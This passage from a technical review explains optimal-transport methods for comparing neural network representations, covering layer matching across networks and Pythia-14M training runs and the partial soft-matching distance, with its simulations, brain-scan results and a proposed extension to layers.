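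They also claim that a layer of a shallow network is often matched to several neighbouring layers of a deeper one, and that this shows how depth spreads out a computation. The totals force the shallow network's layer to match several layers. The match to neighbouring layers is a real finding, but it would also follow if neighbouring layers were similar to each other, as they usually are in transformers.

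A third level of transport extends the method from networks to training runs. Shah and Khosla took two runs of the small language model Pythia-14M with different seeds, each with 154 saved checkpoints, and filled a new grid with the transport costs between checkpoints from the two runs. The resulting plan roughly matched checkpoints from the same stage of training, while choosing the best match for each checkpoint independently showed no clear pattern. They present this single comparison as a proof of concept.

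### Leaving units and layers unmatched

Transport has to match every unit and layer, including units that are pure noise and layers with no counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this requirement for units. It fixes only the total weight s, between 0 and 1, that the plan must match, so a unit can contribute any amount up to its full weight. Solvers add a dummy unit on each side to absorb the unmatched weight.

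In the four-picture example, setting s to 2/3 leaves out B's third unit. The remaining matches have an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.42 when everything had to match.

Choosing s is difficult because matching less weight nearly always makes the remaining matches look better. Kapoor and colleagues plot the cost against the unmatched share and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. They tested this on two simulated layers with 100 units in common, plus 20 units of noise in one and 90 in the other. The true pairs can carry at most 100/190, or 0.53, of the weight, and the rule gave s = 0.47. This excluded the noise but also lost a few good matches.

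In another simulation, a reference layer had 100 units. One candidate contained all of them plus 60 units of noise, and another contained 80 of them plus 20 unrelated units. Partial matching scored the first candidate higher (0.715 to 0.645), while ordinary soft matching scored the second higher (0.415 to 0.339). Kapoor and colleagues treat the first candidate as the correct choice, which is right if the extra units are noise. If the extra units were features that the reference layer lacked, a researcher might well want them to affect the score.

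On brain scans, they pooled two visual areas from each of two people and measured the share of matched voxels that came from the same area in both. Partial matching improved on ordinary soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas. For one pair, the share rose from 0.833 to 0.971, though partial matching used only 42% of the voxels. Simply excluding voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.3 did about as well, giving a higher share of correct matches than partial matching in eight of the 15 pairs, a lower share in six and the same share in one. Partial matching is more useful for artificial networks, whose units have no measurement noise to filter on but may still lack a counterpart.

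Mathematically, partial matching works for layers as well as units. On the invented grid, a layer plan that matches 3/4 of the weight leaves out B4 and returns the one-to-one assignment, with a score of 0.80. With partial matching, ViT-MAE Base would also not have had to match every layer of ViT-MAE Huge. But Kapoor and colleagues tested partial matching only on units, and a version for layers would need several additions.

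First, it would need another way to decide how much to match, because a curve for a dozen layers has too few distinct steps to show a reliable bend. One option is to set a minimum score and match layers only where doing so adds more than that. On the invented grid, any minimum between 0.74 and 0.76 leaves out B4 and keeps the other three pairs. A researcher could take the minimum from scores on shuffled inputs, so that a layer stays unmatched if its similarity to the other network is no better than chance. Using the same minimum for every pair of networks would also make their plans easier to compare than using the same s, which forces equal shares to match however much the networks have in common.

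The result would have to include the unmatched share alongside the score, because two networks that match at 0.80 over all their layers are more alike than two that match at 0.80 over a third of them. Partial transport also violates the triangle inequality, which makes it unsuitable for clustering networks, although Kapoor and colleagues point to a recent variant that satisfies it.

Finally, someone would have to test it on networks where the right answer is known. For example, a researcher could delete a few layers from a copy of a trained network, retrain the copy briefly, and check whether the plan leaves those layers of the original unmatched. The researcher could also insert repeated layers to test for the opposite error, which is discarding copies that should be matched to the layer they came from.
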